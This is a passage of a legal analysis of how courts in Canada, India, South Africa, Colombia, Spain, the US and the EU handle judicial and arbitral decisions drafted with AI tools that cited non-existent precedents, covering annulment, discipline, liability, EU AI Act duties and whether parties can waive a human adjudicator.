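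The Supreme Court of India has made this inquiry largely unnecessary. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), a company tribunal had relied on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the other three were real but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The bank, which had won before the tribunal, said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited them. The justices suspected AI and condemned its careless use. But their rule depends on whether the material is fake, so it would probably also cover a precedent that a judge had invented without AI.

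### Whether the adjudicator still decided

In ARIHQ's case, the health authority also argued that Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure does not list AI use as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but relied on a listed ground, failure to follow the applicable arbitration procedure. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already held that this ground can cover faults in the deliberations as well as in the hearing.

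Sheehan gave several reasons why arbitrators must decide cases themselves. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Writing the reasons for a decision is part of making it, because it tests a first impression. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret from outsiders. Whoever decides must also hear the case, since a party has not really been heard if someone else makes the decision.

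The rule still allows research assistants, clerks, translation and help with citations, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting. It is arguably stricter than South Africa's ruling on arbitrators' assistants, because Sheehan treated drafting the award as the chosen arbitrator's own job.

From the false references, Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abandoned his role of reviewing the outcome. The failure to check is as good as proved, because looking up almost any of the references would have exposed the problem. Delegation is harder to prove. The same references could have appeared in the award if the arbitrator had:

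- decided that the clause was valid and then asked a chatbot for authorities to support this;
- written the analysis and asked an AI tool to improve it, which added the references; or
- asked an AI tool whether the clause was valid and copied its answer.

Only the last of these is clearly a delegation of the decision. It fits the evidence well, because all the authorities in the arbitrator's own analysis were false and concerned the point that decided the case. An arbitrator who had researched the question independently would probably have found at least one real decision. Delegation may therefore have been more likely than not, which is all the civil standard requires, but Sheehan went too far in calling the conclusion "inevitable".

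The court had a legal reason to treat the problem as delegation rather than carelessness. A Quebec court cannot annul an award for reasoning that is wrong or even "legally tenuous", and an unchecked citation looks like ordinary bad reasoning. The court may review delegation, however, because it is a procedural fault.

The court could have relied on a narrower ground, the lack of reasons. The Court of Appeal has upheld the annulment of an award that gave no reasons although the parties had agreed that it should. An award that cites only invented authorities arguably gives no real reasons on the disputed point. On this ground, Sheehan would not have had to guess what the arbitrator did in private, but the court would have come closer to judging the quality of the arbitrator's reasons.

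Canadian courts are slower to draw this kind of inference about judges. In *Cojocaru*, the Supreme Court of Canada presumed that the trial judge had considered the case, even though the judge had copied most of the judgment from one side. The health authority relied on Federal Court rulings that upheld visa decisions made with Chinook, government software that displays applicants' information in a spreadsheet. Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had decided, and because Chinook does not make decisions.

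Colombia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, concluded that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge who used it and that there was no violation of due process. It based this on the order of the judgment, which set out the judge's position, the constitutional rules and the relevant precedent, applied them to the child's case, and only then turned to ChatGPT. The court did find that the judge had not fully met the principles of transparency and responsibility, although he had protected the child's privacy by not entering personal data.

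A judge can consult a chatbot first and put its answers last, so the order of a written ruling is weak evidence of how the judge reached it. But the judge was upholding another judge's ruling from December 2022, which had already granted the exemption, so the result is unlikely to have come from ChatGPT. The Corte Constitucional also said that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning in interpreting facts, weighing evidence or justifying and adopting a decision, because that would violate due process and the right to be tried by one's lawful judge.

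Another Colombian case, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STP21973-2025* (2025), provided better evidence of timing. Before closing arguments in a criminal trial, the defence found a draft ruling in the digital file that convicted the defendant and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The trial judge explained that a member of staff had uploaded a working draft by mistake and that it was only a base to which the judge would add the closing arguments. But the draft already evaluated the evidence and reached conclusions about guilt. According to El Cronista, the justices also found signs of generative AI in the analysis of the evidence. They held that the draft raised reasonable doubts about the judge's neutrality.

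The timing of the draft mattered far more than the use of AI, since a clerk's draft would have shown the same prejudgment. In similar cases, the date on a draft may be the defence's best evidence.

In South Africa, Opperman based the duty to decide on section 34 of the Constitution, which entitles everyone to have a legal dispute decided "in a fair public hearing before a court" or another independent tribunal. She reasoned that law has to be verifiable, so non-existent cases and jumbled quotations are not law. She would have found a breach if she had been able to conclude that the reasoning was AI-generated and that a machine was the true decision-maker.

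The law firm Webber Wentzel's comment *The right to a human judge* takes its title from this idea, but the court did not apply such a right. The other two judges saw no need to discuss AI, so Opperman's reading may persuade later courts but does not bind them.

### Whether a correct result saves the decision

Under the test that Sheehan applied, a court may annul an award for a significant breach that calls the integrity of the arbitration into question, but not for a minor irregularity that could not have affected the result. The court must weigh how serious the breach was in the context of the case, whether it undermined the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. Sheehan found the breach serious because the non-existent authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning.

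But the arbitrator may well have been right. ARIHQ and Osman had also argued that enforcing the 90-day clause was contrary to public policy. Sheehan rejected that argument partly because the Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract despite the same objection. A real precedent therefore supported the result, even if the arbitrator had not cited it. The point was still open to dispute, since another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue.

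A court hearing an annulment case may not review the merits, so it cannot excuse a breach by deciding that the arbitrator got the answer right. Sheehan asked instead what a party could reasonably believe, and found that the breach "likely had a significant impact on the outcome" because a party could think that a proper look at the case law would have made the arbitrator reconsider. This approach measures the effect of the breach without deciding the dispute, but it is generous to the losing party, who will nearly always believe that more care would have helped.

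Sheehan set out the judgment's limits. An award does not have to be annulled whenever it contains a false reference or the arbitrator used AI to help draft it, since the AI use may have been minimal or concerned a less important issue. The result may also differ on appeal or judicial review, where a court might uphold a decision that is free of error or reasonable despite a procedural breach. Sookman (2026) described the arbitrator's use of AI in writing the reasons as the basis of the annulment. The Arbitration Matters case note *Québec* states more precisely that AI use was not itself the issue.

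The Supreme Court of India, by contrast, held in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* that a decision that relies on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result. A court must set such a decision aside "even if an iota" of fake material entered the process.

The Supreme Court applied this rule even though the bank had an argument that did not depend on any of the six precedents. Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed another company's loans, and one of its suspended directors argued that corporate restructuring had ended the guarantee. An appeal tribunal had rejected this argument because a clause in the guarantee deed expressly kept the guarantee in force after a merger. The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions without considering whether they were right.

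There are good reasons for a strict rule. It is simple to apply and gives tribunals a strong incentive to check citations. It also prevents an appeal court from covering up a careless judgment by finding better authorities. The appeal tribunal in this case had repeated the false citations without noticing they were false, so the ordinary safeguard of an appeal had already failed.

But the burden falls mainly on the winning side, which may have done nothing wrong. A debtor with no defence can gain months by searching the judgment for a bad reference. Treating the decision as no decision at all also creates doubt about everything people did because of it. The tribunal had appointed an insolvency professional and frozen claims against the company in August 2024, some 22 months before the Supreme Court ruled. Quebec's approach is better for a false citation on a side issue, but India's is easier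 to justify when false authorities are the only support for a disputed point.

In *FJL v TGO*, by contrast, the father's counsel conceded that the errors did not make the acting judge's decision a nullity, and everyone else agreed. Two of the judges upheld the enforcement order because they thought it was correct. Opperman quoted the Indian ruling at length but did not follow it. She considered the enforcement question from scratch, using real authorities, and reached the same result as the acting judge.

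### One invented case on four routes

The kind of review matters a great deal. Suppose a builder claims payment for extra work and loses because the notice was late. Real precedents support that result, but the decision cites only one case, which does not exist. The decision-maker could be a judge, a public compensation board or an arbitrator.

| Route | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
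| Appeal for error | Was the order wrong? | The order stands, except in India |
| Judicial review | Did the public body act lawfully, and do its reasons support the decision? | Varies by country; the case may go back for new reasons |
| Annulment of an award | Was there a serious fault of procedure or jurisdiction, or a conflict with public policy? | Uncertain, because the false case was the only authority |
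| Enforcement of a foreign award | Does one of the treaty's grounds for refusal apply? | The court probably enforces the award |

**Appeal.** In England, an appeal succeeds if the decision was wrong, or if it was unjust because of a serious irregularity. The builder would probably lose, since the appeal judges can cite the real precedents themselves. An appeal court may still send the case back, as the Georgia court did. That makes more sense when the right answer depends on evidence the appeal judges have not heard.

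**Judicial review.** A court reviewing a public body often has less freedom to supply better reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave, so the compensation board would probably have to decide again. Canadian courts start from a similar position, but under *Vavilov* (2019) they may decline to send a case back if only one result is possible.

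English courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would highly likely have been substantially the same without the error. The builder could therefore win in Washington but lose in London on the same facts. A court can also step in before the final review. In *Molawa*, a South African case described in *Ghost authorities* (Hugo and Poshodi, 2026), the chair of a disciplinary hearing had cited cases that did not exist. The judge stayed the proceedings until a court could review the rulings.

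Many countries base their **annulment** rules on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for arbitration statutes. Article 34 lists the only grounds for setting an award aside, and Quebec's list is very similar. A mistake of law is not among them, so the builder cannot simply argue that the case is fake. The builder's best argument is that the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, either by delegating the decision or by failing to give the reasons that the Model Law normally requires.

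One invented case is much weaker evidence of delegation than five. But it was the only authority, so a court that followed Sheehan could still find the breach serious. The builder could also argue public policy, but that argument is weak in Quebec. The court looks at the award's result, not its reasoning, and refusing a claim because of late notice offends no fundamental principle.

**Enforcement abroad.** If the builder had to pay the other side's costs and kept money in another country, the winner could ask a court there to enforce the award. Article V of the New York Convention lists grounds for refusal that largely match those in the Model Law, and the party resisting enforcement has to prove most of them. One ground is conflict with the enforcing country's public policy, which courts usually interpret narrowly. Under the article, a court "may" refuse, so a judge can enforce an award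 despite a minor defect. A refusal would protect the builder's money only in that country, because it does not cancel the award.

A court in the country of arbitration can do more, because if it annuls the award, courts elsewhere may refuse to enforce it for that reason alone. The builder should check the citations quickly, because the Model Law allows only three months to apply for annulment. ARIHQ and Osman had the same time limit in Quebec and filed their applications just before it ended.

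### What the court orders

Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The need for a new arbitrator follows from the finding of delegation, because the parties could hardly trust the same person to reconsider the case independently. But the health authority has to argue the point again even though it did not cause the problem, and the new arbitrator may dismiss the claim for the same reason, this time citing real precedents.

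Under Article 34(4) of the Model Law, a court can suspend the annulment case and give the tribunal a chance to remove the defect, which is less drastic than annulling the award. This would suit an award with one false citation on a minor point. It would be a bad way to deal with suspected delegation to AI, because the arbitrator could find real cases that supported the same conclusion without reconsidering it.

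The Supreme Court of India sent the insolvency case back to the tribunal and asked it to decide, preferably within two weeks. Until then, the parties had to keep things as they were. The short deadline reduces the harm from delay but leaves the tribunal little time to check its authorities.

The South African judges could settle the matter themselves because they were hearing an appeal and had the full papers. Sending the enforcement question back would have left the children's schooling uncertain in the middle of the school year. Opperman referred the acting judge's conduct separately to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. The mother could therefore keep a correct order without the court excusing how the acting judge had written the judgment. Courts annulling an award can't settle the matter themselves, because they have no power to decide the dispute for the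 arbitrator.

Colombia's Constitutional Court upheld the ruling on the child's medical fees and extended the insurer's duty to pay for transport, for reasons unrelated to AI. Because it had found no due process violation, it addressed the use of ChatGPT through a general order giving the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance. It also noted that parties in other cases could challenge a judge's use of AI by asking the same judge to declare the proceedings void, by appealing, or by bringing a constitutional claim against the decision.

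In the criminal case with the premature draft, Colombia's Supreme Court transferred the trial to another judge but kept the evidence already heard. This spared the witnesses, including the alleged victim, a child, from testifying again, but the new judge will have to assess their credibility from the record.

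## Who answers when something goes wrong

Setting a decision aside gives the losing party another hearing, but it doesn't settle who must explain the mistake, whether the adjudicator should be punished, or who pays for the lost time. Most rules on judicial AI contain some version of "the judge remains responsible". In *FJL v TGO*, the South African case about invented authorities, Justice Opperman wrote that "responsibility for accuracy in all respects rests with the author" (quoted in Mawson, 2026, *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*). That principle is clear, but it settles only one of four questions.

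### Four meanings of "responsible"

Responsibility, in the narrow sense, concerns whose decision it is. Accountability is a duty to explain the decision to someone entitled to ask. Discipline is punishment for breaking a professional duty, and liability is a duty to pay for the loss. The builder's case, in which a judge signed an AI draft that had missed an email acknowledging the debt, shows that one of these can apply without the others.

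| | Question | In the builder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Whose decision is it? | The judge's, whatever wrote the draft |
| Accountability | Who must explain it, and to whom? | The judge, to the parties and an appeal court; it is less clear who must explain why the tool missed the email |
| Discipline | Can anyone punish the judge? | Only for breach of a defined duty, which an honest mistake usually is not |
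| Liability | Who pays for the loss? | Almost never the judge, sometimes the state |

Judges can also account for their use of AI even if nothing has gone wrong. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African case of August 2026 about a repossessed car, the judge disclosed that ChatGPT had matched the borrower's payments to the bank's ledger. Mawson reports that the judge added, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate." The judgment included the calculation, so the borrower could check it against his own bank records. Few of the judges in the cases below explained their use of AI so early.

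### The Spanish judge who left his questions in

A magistrate on a Spanish provincial court uploaded the documents of a case to ChatGPT and used its answers to draft a judgment. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), he presented the draft to the other judges on the panel as his own analysis. He was found out because he forgot to delete his questions and ChatGPT's replies from the text.

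Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official who brings disciplinary cases before Spain's judicial council, argued that the magistrate had evaded his judicial function and produced a judgment that only appeared to be reasoned. He proposed a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine. The public prosecutor's office saw no disciplinary offence and asked the council to drop the case, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026).

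A majority of the council's disciplinary commission fined him €1,000 under Article 418.8 of the Organic Law of the Judiciary, which makes it a serious offence to reveal, outside the established channels, facts or data learned through judicial work. The fine was near the bottom of the €501 to €6,000 range for serious offences. The commission rejected the charge of inexcusable ignorance of judicial duties, the very serious offence behind the proposed suspension, because he had used ChatGPT "as aid and complement, but not as a substitute for judicial functions".

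The judge was therefore fined for a leak. OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026) also lists his failure to tell his colleagues, but the offence does not depend on that. If he had pasted the same answers into the judgment from a tool supplied by the justice ministry, he would probably not have committed it. Only the commission's remark about aid and substitution concerns human control, and it seems generous, because a judge who leaves a chatbot's replies in a judgment can hardly have read the final version closely.

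Disciplinary bodies have good reason to prefer offences like leaks, which are easy to prove without going into the judge's reasoning. *La responsabilidad disciplinaria de jueces y magistrados* (2015) explains that the Spanish council's disciplinary powers stop where the courts' exclusive power to judge begins. If the council could punish a judge for weighing evidence badly, it could punish an unwelcome ruling by calling it careless.

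Portugal has come closer to addressing whether judges check what they cite. The Portugal Post reports that the president of the country's Supreme Court confirmed disciplinary proceedings against judges for gross negligence, after rulings cited precedents that did not exist. A disciplinary body can establish that a case is fictitious without reassessing the ruling's outcome, so punishing judges for citing one threatens judicial independence much less than punishing them for poor reasoning.

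In El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum of Spanish lawyers and judges, one contributor observes that the response to improper use of AI has so far been mainly punitive. Spain has no express procedural rule on whether a judgment written with improper use of AI remains valid, and punishing the judge does not settle that question.

### Two American judges and their staff

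In June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities claim against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of some cases and included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. He withdrew it after a lawyer for the company pointed out the errors. The following month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the statute. He replaced the order but refused the state's request for an explanation.

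Both judges explained themselves in October after Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley wrote to them. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against chambers policy. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, as a drafting assistant. Both drafts had reached the public docket before the usual checks.

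Neals also said he had put the ban in writing, having previously told his staff about it only orally. Wingate said he now requires a second person to review each draft independently, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Printing the cases would have helped catch most of the problems in Neals's opinion, but it would have helped less with Wingate's order. The worst errors there concerned the parties and the wording of the statute, so his second reviewer matters more than the printouts.

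Neither judge claimed that someone else had made the decision, so their responsibility was never in doubt. Accountability worked less well. The state of Mississippi was a party to the case and had a better claim to an explanation than a senator did, yet it asked for one first and got nothing. Making judges answer to politicians about particular cases is also risky. Grassley asked how the errors got in, which is fairly safe, but another senator might ask why a judge had ruled against the government.

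Grassley could not discipline either judge. Under a 1980 statute, other judges handle complaints about federal judges, except complaints that directly concern the merits of a ruling. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

### Invented precedents in Quebec and Andhra Pradesh

According to The Canadian Press, the Quebec decision that La Presse reported in March 2026 also cited case law that did not exist. A disciplinary body would first need to know whether the judge, a clerk or a lawyer had introduced it. In Quebec, complaints about provincially appointed judges go to the Conseil de la magistrature, and those about Superior Court judges to the Canadian Judicial Council. The guidelines that the province's courts published in August create no new offence, but either council could treat them as evidence of what a careful judge does.

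In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, ruled on a property dispute relying on four precedents that did not exist. The judge told the state's High Court that this was a first attempt at using an AI tool and that the citations had seemed genuine. The High Court accepted the explanation and left the order in place because the judge had applied the right legal principles, even though the cases were fictitious. The Supreme Court of India was much harsher.

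The Supreme Court called this a matter of institutional concern in a February 2026 interim order in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*. It said that deciding a case on fake judgments was "misconduct", not an error in decision-making, and that legal consequences would follow. The Court did not punish the judge itself, and discipline would start with the High Court, which had accepted the explanation.

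"Misconduct" seems the wrong word for a first mistake that a junior judge admitted. It would fit a judge who knew that chatbots invent cases and did not bother to check, or who lied about it afterwards. Treating every false citation as misconduct also gives judges more reason to hide how it happened, which courts need to know to prevent the next one. The remark is easier to defend as a warning, since after 2026 few judges will be able to say they did not know the risk.

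### Why the judge rarely pays

Courts often penalize lawyers who cite invented cases. In *Mavundla v MEC* (2025), a South African judge found that only two of the nine cases cited in an application existed, ordered the attorneys to pay the costs of the extra hearings themselves, and referred them to their regulator. Judges who make the same mistake almost never have to pay the parties anything.

Judges' immunity from being sued is strongest in the United States. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), a judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, who was told she was having her appendix removed. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him, because judges are immune for judicial acts even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority. They lose this protection only for non-judicial acts or when they clearly have no jurisdiction at all. Immunity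 this broad would also cover a judge who signed an AI draft without reading it.

The usual justification for judicial immunity is that many losing parties would otherwise sue the judge. Judges would then have to defend old decisions instead of making new ones, and might favour the party more likely to sue. This reasoning does not extend to a court's administrative work. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused immunity to a judge who had dismissed a probation officer, because managing staff is administrative. Buying an AI tool looks administrative too, although a litigant who sued over the purchase would still face the immunities that protect governments.

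Arbitrators have similar protection. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 makes them liable only for acts in bad faith. Spain also allows claims for recklessness, and one succeeded on facts that resemble improper delegation. In a dispute between Puma and its Spanish distributor, two members of a three-person tribunal finalised the award while the third was away. A Madrid court annulled the award, and in 2017 Spain's Supreme Court upheld an order that the two arbitrators each repay Puma €750,000 in fees. An arbitrator who let a chatbot decide would arguably have done something worse, since those two made the decision themselves.

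Many civil-law countries protect the judge but let the injured party claim from the state. Under Article 121 of the Spanish constitution, the state compensates people for judicial error and for the abnormal functioning of the justice system. A claim for judicial error normally needs a prior court ruling that recognises the error, and a successful appeal does not by itself create a right to compensation. A claim for abnormal functioning goes directly to the justice ministry.

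It is uncertain which of these would apply if a ministry's tool left out the builder's email. The tool malfunctioned, which suggests abnormal functioning. But the Consejo General del Poder Judicial gives judges full and exclusive responsibility for decisions made with AI, so the ministry could argue that only the judge made an error. Litigants could then have to take the harder route, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

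In Italy, the state pays for harm caused by a judge's intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. Since 2015, gross negligence has included distorting the facts or the evidence, and an AI summary that includes a witness who never testified would fit that description well. If the negligence was inexcusable, the state must then recover money from the judge, normally up to half a year's salary. Under *Köbler* (2003), people can also bring a claim against any EU member state whose highest court manifestly breaches EU law. In the United States, by contrast, the federal government can rely on the judge's own immunity when someone sues it.

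Even where a claim is possible, the litigant has to prove a loss. If the builder's claim would have failed anyway, the only loss from the invented precedent or missing email is the expense of correcting the error.

### What the court and its supplier owe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on institutions rather than on judges. Under Article 16, the provider of a high-risk system must:

- build it to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, logging and human oversight;
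- run a quality management system, and keep technical documentation and the logs under its control;
- assess its conformity, sign a declaration to that effect and register the system before sale; and
- correct a system that does not comply.

Providers of court tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside certifier, so the CE mark on such a product gives a buyer little assurance.

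Article 26 requires deployers, including courts, to assign competent overseers and keep logs. If a court discovers a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Public bodies must also register their use of a high-risk system, and may not use one that its provider failed to register as required.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. A court would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The part on oversight could be useful because a court that wrote "a judge will review each draft" would have to consider how many drafts that meant per day, and would leave a record that a litigant or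 journalist could later ask about. The court must send the results to the supervising authority, but the Act does not require it to publish the full assessment.

These duties can only be enforced if it is clear who the provider and deployer are, which is less obvious in a court than in a company. A ministry that has a drafting tool built and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its authority, which could be the ministry, the court or, less plausibly, the individual judge. If the ministry is both, it has to supply the warnings, follow them and report itself when they fail. Each country should decide who holds each role before the duties start to apply in December 2027, because otherwise every institution will be able to claim that another is responsible.

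The Act's penalties are also weaker for courts than for companies. A private provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined. The Act gives litigants no right to damages. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for losing a lawsuit.

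The court is then left with its contract with the supplier, and it has most leverage before signing. It should use that leverage to obtain test results on documents like its own, prompt notice of faults and updates, access for auditors, and a duty to help when a party challenges a decision. The European Commission has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, but they leave liability for the parties to negotiate. Suppliers will normally try to cap their liability at a fraction of the price. A court could reasonably accept a cap for ordinary errors, which judges are there to catch, and refuse one for defects that the supplier knew about and concealed.

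**Auditors.** Someone outside the supplier has to check its work, but a government auditor who could inspect judges' drafts could use that access to pressure them. Under the AI Act, market surveillance must not affect judicial independence. A Spanish AI bill, before parliament since June 2026, would make the judicial council's data-protection directorate the supervisor.

Ramírez (2026), in *La inutilidad del órgano de protección de datos del CGPJ*, criticises the directorate for barely investigating leaks of court documents and having no power to sanction them. It closes complaints once it has ruled out the court as the source, reasoning that investigating further would conflict with the right to information. That may be a fair reading of its limited powers over journalists' sources, but a supervisor of AI suppliers will need to investigate much more thoroughly.

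It would help to keep auditing tools separate from supervising judges. Outside specialists can test a drafting tool on closed cases and publish how often it misses a document without knowing what any judge did with a draft. Logs that identify individual judges should stay within the judiciary, be kept from whoever decides on promotions, and be opened only for an appeal or a specific complaint. Brazil's register shows that outsiders can help prompt audits without gaining access to deliberations.

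### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes accidents involving automated systems in which the blame falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the human protects the system and the companies behind it from scrutiny. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after iced-up sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish draws attention to the cockpit's design, which gave the pilots little practice at flying by hand and then left them to take over in very difficult conditions.

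The judges described above fit this idea badly. The Spanish magistrate and the judge in Andhra Pradesh chose their own tools and could easily have checked the output. Neals and Wingate ran their own chambers. Nobody imposed a system on any of these judges, and blaming them did not shield a ministry.

A better test is a judge with a heavy caseload who uses a tool supplied by the ministry. Suppose the ministry knows from testing that the tool often skips email attachments, but tells judges only that AI can make mistakes. It also raises the number of cases each judge must close. The judge spends 20 minutes on the draft in the builder's case, checks every citation, and signs. When the email comes to light, only the judge's name is on the judgment.

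This judge had some control and could have refused the draft or read the whole file. But reading every file in full would have caused delays, and judges are punished for those too. apd.cat's *Tarragona* describes a Spanish magistrate whom the council fined €500 for late judgments, although his output in 2024 was 264% of the official norm. The commission's majority blamed poor organisation, and three dissenters wanted a fine of €2,000 because he knew his way of selecting cases was causing the delays. He was partly to blame, but a colleague who read about the case would not conclude that the safe course is to slow down and check.

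Elish's idea therefore applies quite well to this judge's reputation and disciplinary record. It applies less well to the financial loss, because the judge is immune and the builder bears the loss unless the state pays. If "the judge remains responsible", nobody else has to answer for the error, which may matter more to a litigant than whether the judge is blamed unfairly.

The best reply is that undivided responsibility keeps judges careful. A judge who can blame the software has less reason to check it, and when several institutions share the blame, each can wait for another to act. Judges can come to rely too much on AI even when they can't blame it. Montalbán Losada, a judge, warns in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a publication of a Spanish judges' association, that judges may continue to sign their decisions while gradually losing intellectual authorship of them (Montalbán Losada,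 Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026). Perich Sene and Sanchez Perez (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial, Justicia y Estado de Derecho*, likewise count "moral outsourcing" among the main risks of AI in courts.

Experimental evidence supports the reply. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. This favours making judges answer for their decisions, but it matters what they answer for, because a judge whose superiors count only closed cases is accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

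Holding judges responsible also helps only when they are able to do what is expected of them. It may get a judge to open the file, but it cannot give the judge more time or reveal a defect that the ministry did not disclose. And if the judge takes all the blame, the ministry has less reason to fix the tool.

The judge can be solely responsible for the decision while the ministry is accountable for the software and the caseload. Holding one accountable does not have to reduce the other's responsibility. A disciplinary body would ask what the judge knew about the tool and had time to check, and then ask the same of whoever supplied it.

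Spanish law on judicial delay already involves a similar inquiry. In a May 2026 ruling published in the official gazette, BOE (2026), the Constitutional Court faulted a judge's three-month suspension because the authorities had not considered adjustments that might have relieved her court. Her case concerned disability, so it is only an analogy. In another case, published in BOE (2026) in August, the disciplinary rulings gave detailed reasons why a judge with a very large backlog was still to blame, and she had already served a suspension for the same offence. Considering working conditions therefore need not excuse every judge. If the ministry had warned its judges about email attachments, the judge in the builder's case would have had little excuse for not opening them.

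## Whether a human adjudicator can be dispensed with

The rules on control, disclosure and liability all assume that a human decides. Some litigants might prefer a system that ruled on their case overnight for a small fee, with nobody reviewing it. They could choose one if a human decision is a right of the parties, which they can waive as they can waive an appeal. But if adjudication is valid only when a human decides, the parties' agreement cannot give the system's ruling legal force. The question must be answered separately for courts and arbitration, because a judge's power comes from the state and an arbitrator's comes from a contract.

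### Waiving a human judge

Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, suggests that courts could try AI decisions in minor cases if all the parties consent. He was about to contest a traffic ticket and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot", since human judges have biases and blind spots too. Civil claimants who settle and most criminal defendants, who plead guilty, already give up more than this, because no judge ever weighs the evidence in their cases.

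In *CFTC v. Schor* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that litigants can waive their personal right to have a federal judge with life tenure decide their case. But the same guarantee also protects the judiciary's place in the structure of government, and private parties cannot waive that protection. In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), the court let bankruptcy judges, who lack life tenure, decide certain claims with the parties' consent, partly because tenured judges keep control over the process. An AI ruling made with the parties' consent would have its best chance of being upheld on similar terms, with a judge who supervised the system and could take back any case. Both precedents involved human decision-makers, so neither settles whether software can hold judicial power at all.

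Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It does not specify that the tribunal must be human, presumably because the drafters did not consider an alternative in 1950. A parliament could establish an AI tribunal by statute, but it would be hard to call the tribunal independent if a ministry bought and configured it and could update it at short notice.

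The GDPR suggests a compromise. Under Article 22, a person can explicitly consent to a solely automated decision but keeps the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

Consent is also a weaker justification in court than it looks, because the state controls the alternative, a hearing before a judge. If that hearing takes two years and an AI ruling takes a day, nearly everyone with a small claim will consent, and a government could cause such delays by appointing too few judges. Some judgments also affect people who never consented, such as the children in a custody case or the other creditors of a bankrupt company. The case for letting people waive a human judge is therefore much stronger for a traffic ticket or an unpaid invoice than for custody or prison.

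### Waiving a human arbitrator

Letting the parties to an arbitration choose software to decide their dispute raises a difficulty, because the winner will want the state to enforce the award, and the state decides what counts as one. Otherwise the step seems small, since parties already replace the judge with someone they choose, who need not be a lawyer. *We Built Judge.AI* argues for taking this step, calling automated arbitration predictable, efficient and cheap.

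In France, Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person with full legal capacity to act as an arbitrator. Its drafters meant to exclude companies, but the wording excludes software just as clearly. The article governs domestic arbitration, and the code does not extend it to international cases. Spain's arbitration statute also refers to natural persons. The UNCITRAL Model Law and the US Federal Arbitration Act contain no such wording, so an award made without a human arbitrator would be a test case in most countries.

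A French reform of 2019 explicitly bars online arbitration services from relying solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. A service that uses any such processing must tell the parties and obtain their express consent. The parties can therefore agree to AI assistance but not to arbitration without a human, at least where personal data is involved.

Parties who want no human adjudicator could instead agree in an ordinary contract that a program will fix the sum owed, much as companies let an accountant fix the price of shares. The result would bind them as a term of their contract, but it would not be an arbitral award, so the winner would have to sue for breach and could not use the New York Convention to collect abroad. That might not matter much for a small domestic debt, but it would remove one of the main reasons to arbitrate a cross-border claim.

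Consent to arbitration must also be freely given. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, could compete professionally only if she accepted arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that she had not freely waived her Article 6 rights, so the arbitration had to offer the same guarantees as a court. An employee or customer whose standard contract requires an AI tribunal is in much the same position.

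### What arbitral guidance allows

A 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, advises arbitrators not to hand over their decision-making powers to AI, and to avoid giving it tasks that could influence their procedural or substantive decisions. It encourages them to consult the parties before using an AI tool, and not to use it if the parties disagree about it. An arbitrator remains responsible for every part of the award.

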